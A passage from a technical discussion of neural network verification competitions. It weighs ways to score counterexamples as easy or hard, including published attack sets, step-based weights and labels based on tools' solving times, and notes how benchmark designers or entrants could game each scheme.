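A strong ensemble of attacks can also miss violations that a verifier finds. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) added a local search to the Marabou verifier. The search sets each ReLU to active or inactive, measures how far the resulting solution is from a consistent run of the network, and changes one setting at a time to reduce that distance. Starting from perturbations that AutoAttack had found, the verifier found smaller ones for 53.3% of 120 instances, with a median reduction of 22%. If a benchmark had used a radius between the two perturbation sizes, filtering with AutoAttack would have left a violated instance in it.

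The same search settled 742 of 990 instances, compared with 673 for ERAN. Most of the gain came from violated instances, which shows that hard violated instances can measure progress in verification.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, use branch and bound as an attack. They search over combinations of active and inactive neurons instead of following gradients through the input box. Zhang's talk on the method describes test instances that no verifier could prove and that had survived AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. The method found counterexamples for some of them, and it is now part of α,β-CROWN. A rule that discounts every violation an attack finds could therefore discount violations that only branch and bound can find, so the rule has to specify which attacks count as simple.

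### A published set of attacks

Organisers could publish a fixed set of attacks, including their code, loss functions and budget. Measuring the budget in passes through the network, as *AttackBench* does, would make it independent of the hardware. An instance would count as easy if any attack in the set succeeded. The set should contain different kinds of attack, and at least one should use the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score as its loss.

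The set of attacks would need only modest computing time if organisers ran it after the competition, and only on instances with an accepted counterexample. The 2026 regular track had about 1,200 of these, and SuperSimple's PGD found counterexamples for 1,007. If the set found those quickly and ran for a minute on each of the remaining 200 or so, it would take three to four hours. Running it on all 3,373 instances would take about 40 hours but might expose false proofs. The programming would probably be more work, since *AttackBench* covers only image classifiers and the competition has many other kinds of property.

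Many verifier teams also propose benchmarks and could influence the labels that way, though not through their tools' answers. A team could choose radii just above the critical ones, where the published attacks often fail but its own may succeed. It could also multiply a classifier's output scores by 1,000, which changes none of its answers but can make cross-entropy gradients vanish. A loss based on the margin between output scores avoids this problem. Drawing the random seed after teams submit their benchmarks would stop them from selecting instances that the attacks miss with a known seed.

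As with a filter, tools whose attacks resemble the published ones are at a disadvantage. A tool with an unusual attack earns 10 points for each violation that the published attacks miss, even if it finds the violation in a second. This rewards new attacks, which the competition may want, but it does not measure how well a tool proves properties.

Organisers can reduce this bias by adding attacks each year. A new attack can only move violations from hard to easy, since a counterexample never stops being valid. Organisers can also test their set of attacks on known violations. *SoundnessBench* mentions earlier work by Zimmermann and colleagues, who planted counterexamples in networks to identify weak attacks.

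### A weight based on the attack's effort

A sliding weight could depend on how many steps the attack takes instead of on how many of its runs fail. If the attack needs $n$ gradient steps to find a counterexample and its budget is $N$ steps, one possible rule is

$$\text{points} = 1 + 9 \times \frac{\log n}{\log N}$$

If the attack has a budget of 100,000 steps, a violation it finds after ten steps earns 2.8 points, one it finds after 1,000 earns 6.4, and one it misses earns 10. Steps are a better measure than seconds because running time also depends on the machine and on how long the program takes to start.

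The number of steps varies with the seed. For a violation that takes many independent restarts to find, the logarithmic rule limits the standard deviation between runs to about one point, and averaging the points from ten runs reduces it to about 0.3. At a minute per run, ten runs on each of the 200 or so violations that are hardest to find would take about 33 hours, much less time than running one verifier on the whole competition.

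A designer would also gain less by manipulating a benchmark. Doubling the number of steps the attack needs gains about half a point per violation, whereas pushing an instance across a fixed boundary gains nine. The bias towards tools with unusual attacks remains, since a violation that takes PGD 50,000 steps may take another method only ten steps. Using the lowest number of steps across several attacks would reduce this bias but require more computation.

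### A label based on the tools' own times

Organisers could instead call an instance easy if, for example, three tools settle it within a few seconds. They wouldn't need to run a separate attack or know whether an attack or branch and bound found a counterexample, and the competition already records the times.

Such a rule would probably have worked well on marabou-cifar10. If OVAL found all the violations in the benchmark, 53 in total, then α,β-CROWN, ERAN and OVAL tied for first place on at least 42 of the 52 that randgen missed. The rule would then have discounted most of the violations, whereas randgen's label applied to only one.

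But entrants could manipulate it by delaying their answers. Since 2023 there has been no speed bonus, so a tool loses no points by waiting, as long as it answers within the time limit. Suppose exactly three tools find a set of 40 violations quickly, and one of them has only 20 proofs while the best has 40. If the tool with 20 proofs waits until the cutoff has passed, all 40 violations return to full value and its benchmark score rises from 55 to 75. The strongest prover gains nothing by waiting, because its score is 100 either way.

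Using the previous year's tools to set the labels, as the Pseudo-Boolean Competition did, removes most of this incentive. Running a tool for ten seconds on each of the 3,373 instances would take a little over nine hours. The organisers would also have to choose tools that differ enough. Debona, for example, began as a copy of VeriNet's code, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence about an instance than agreement between unrelated tools.

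This label does not depend on resemblance to one chosen attack, but it lowers the value of whatever most of the selected tools do well. It also depends on how many of those tools can load a network, so an easy violation on an unusual architecture may keep its full value. Its main advantage over the other two methods is that it can identify easy proofs as well as easy violations.
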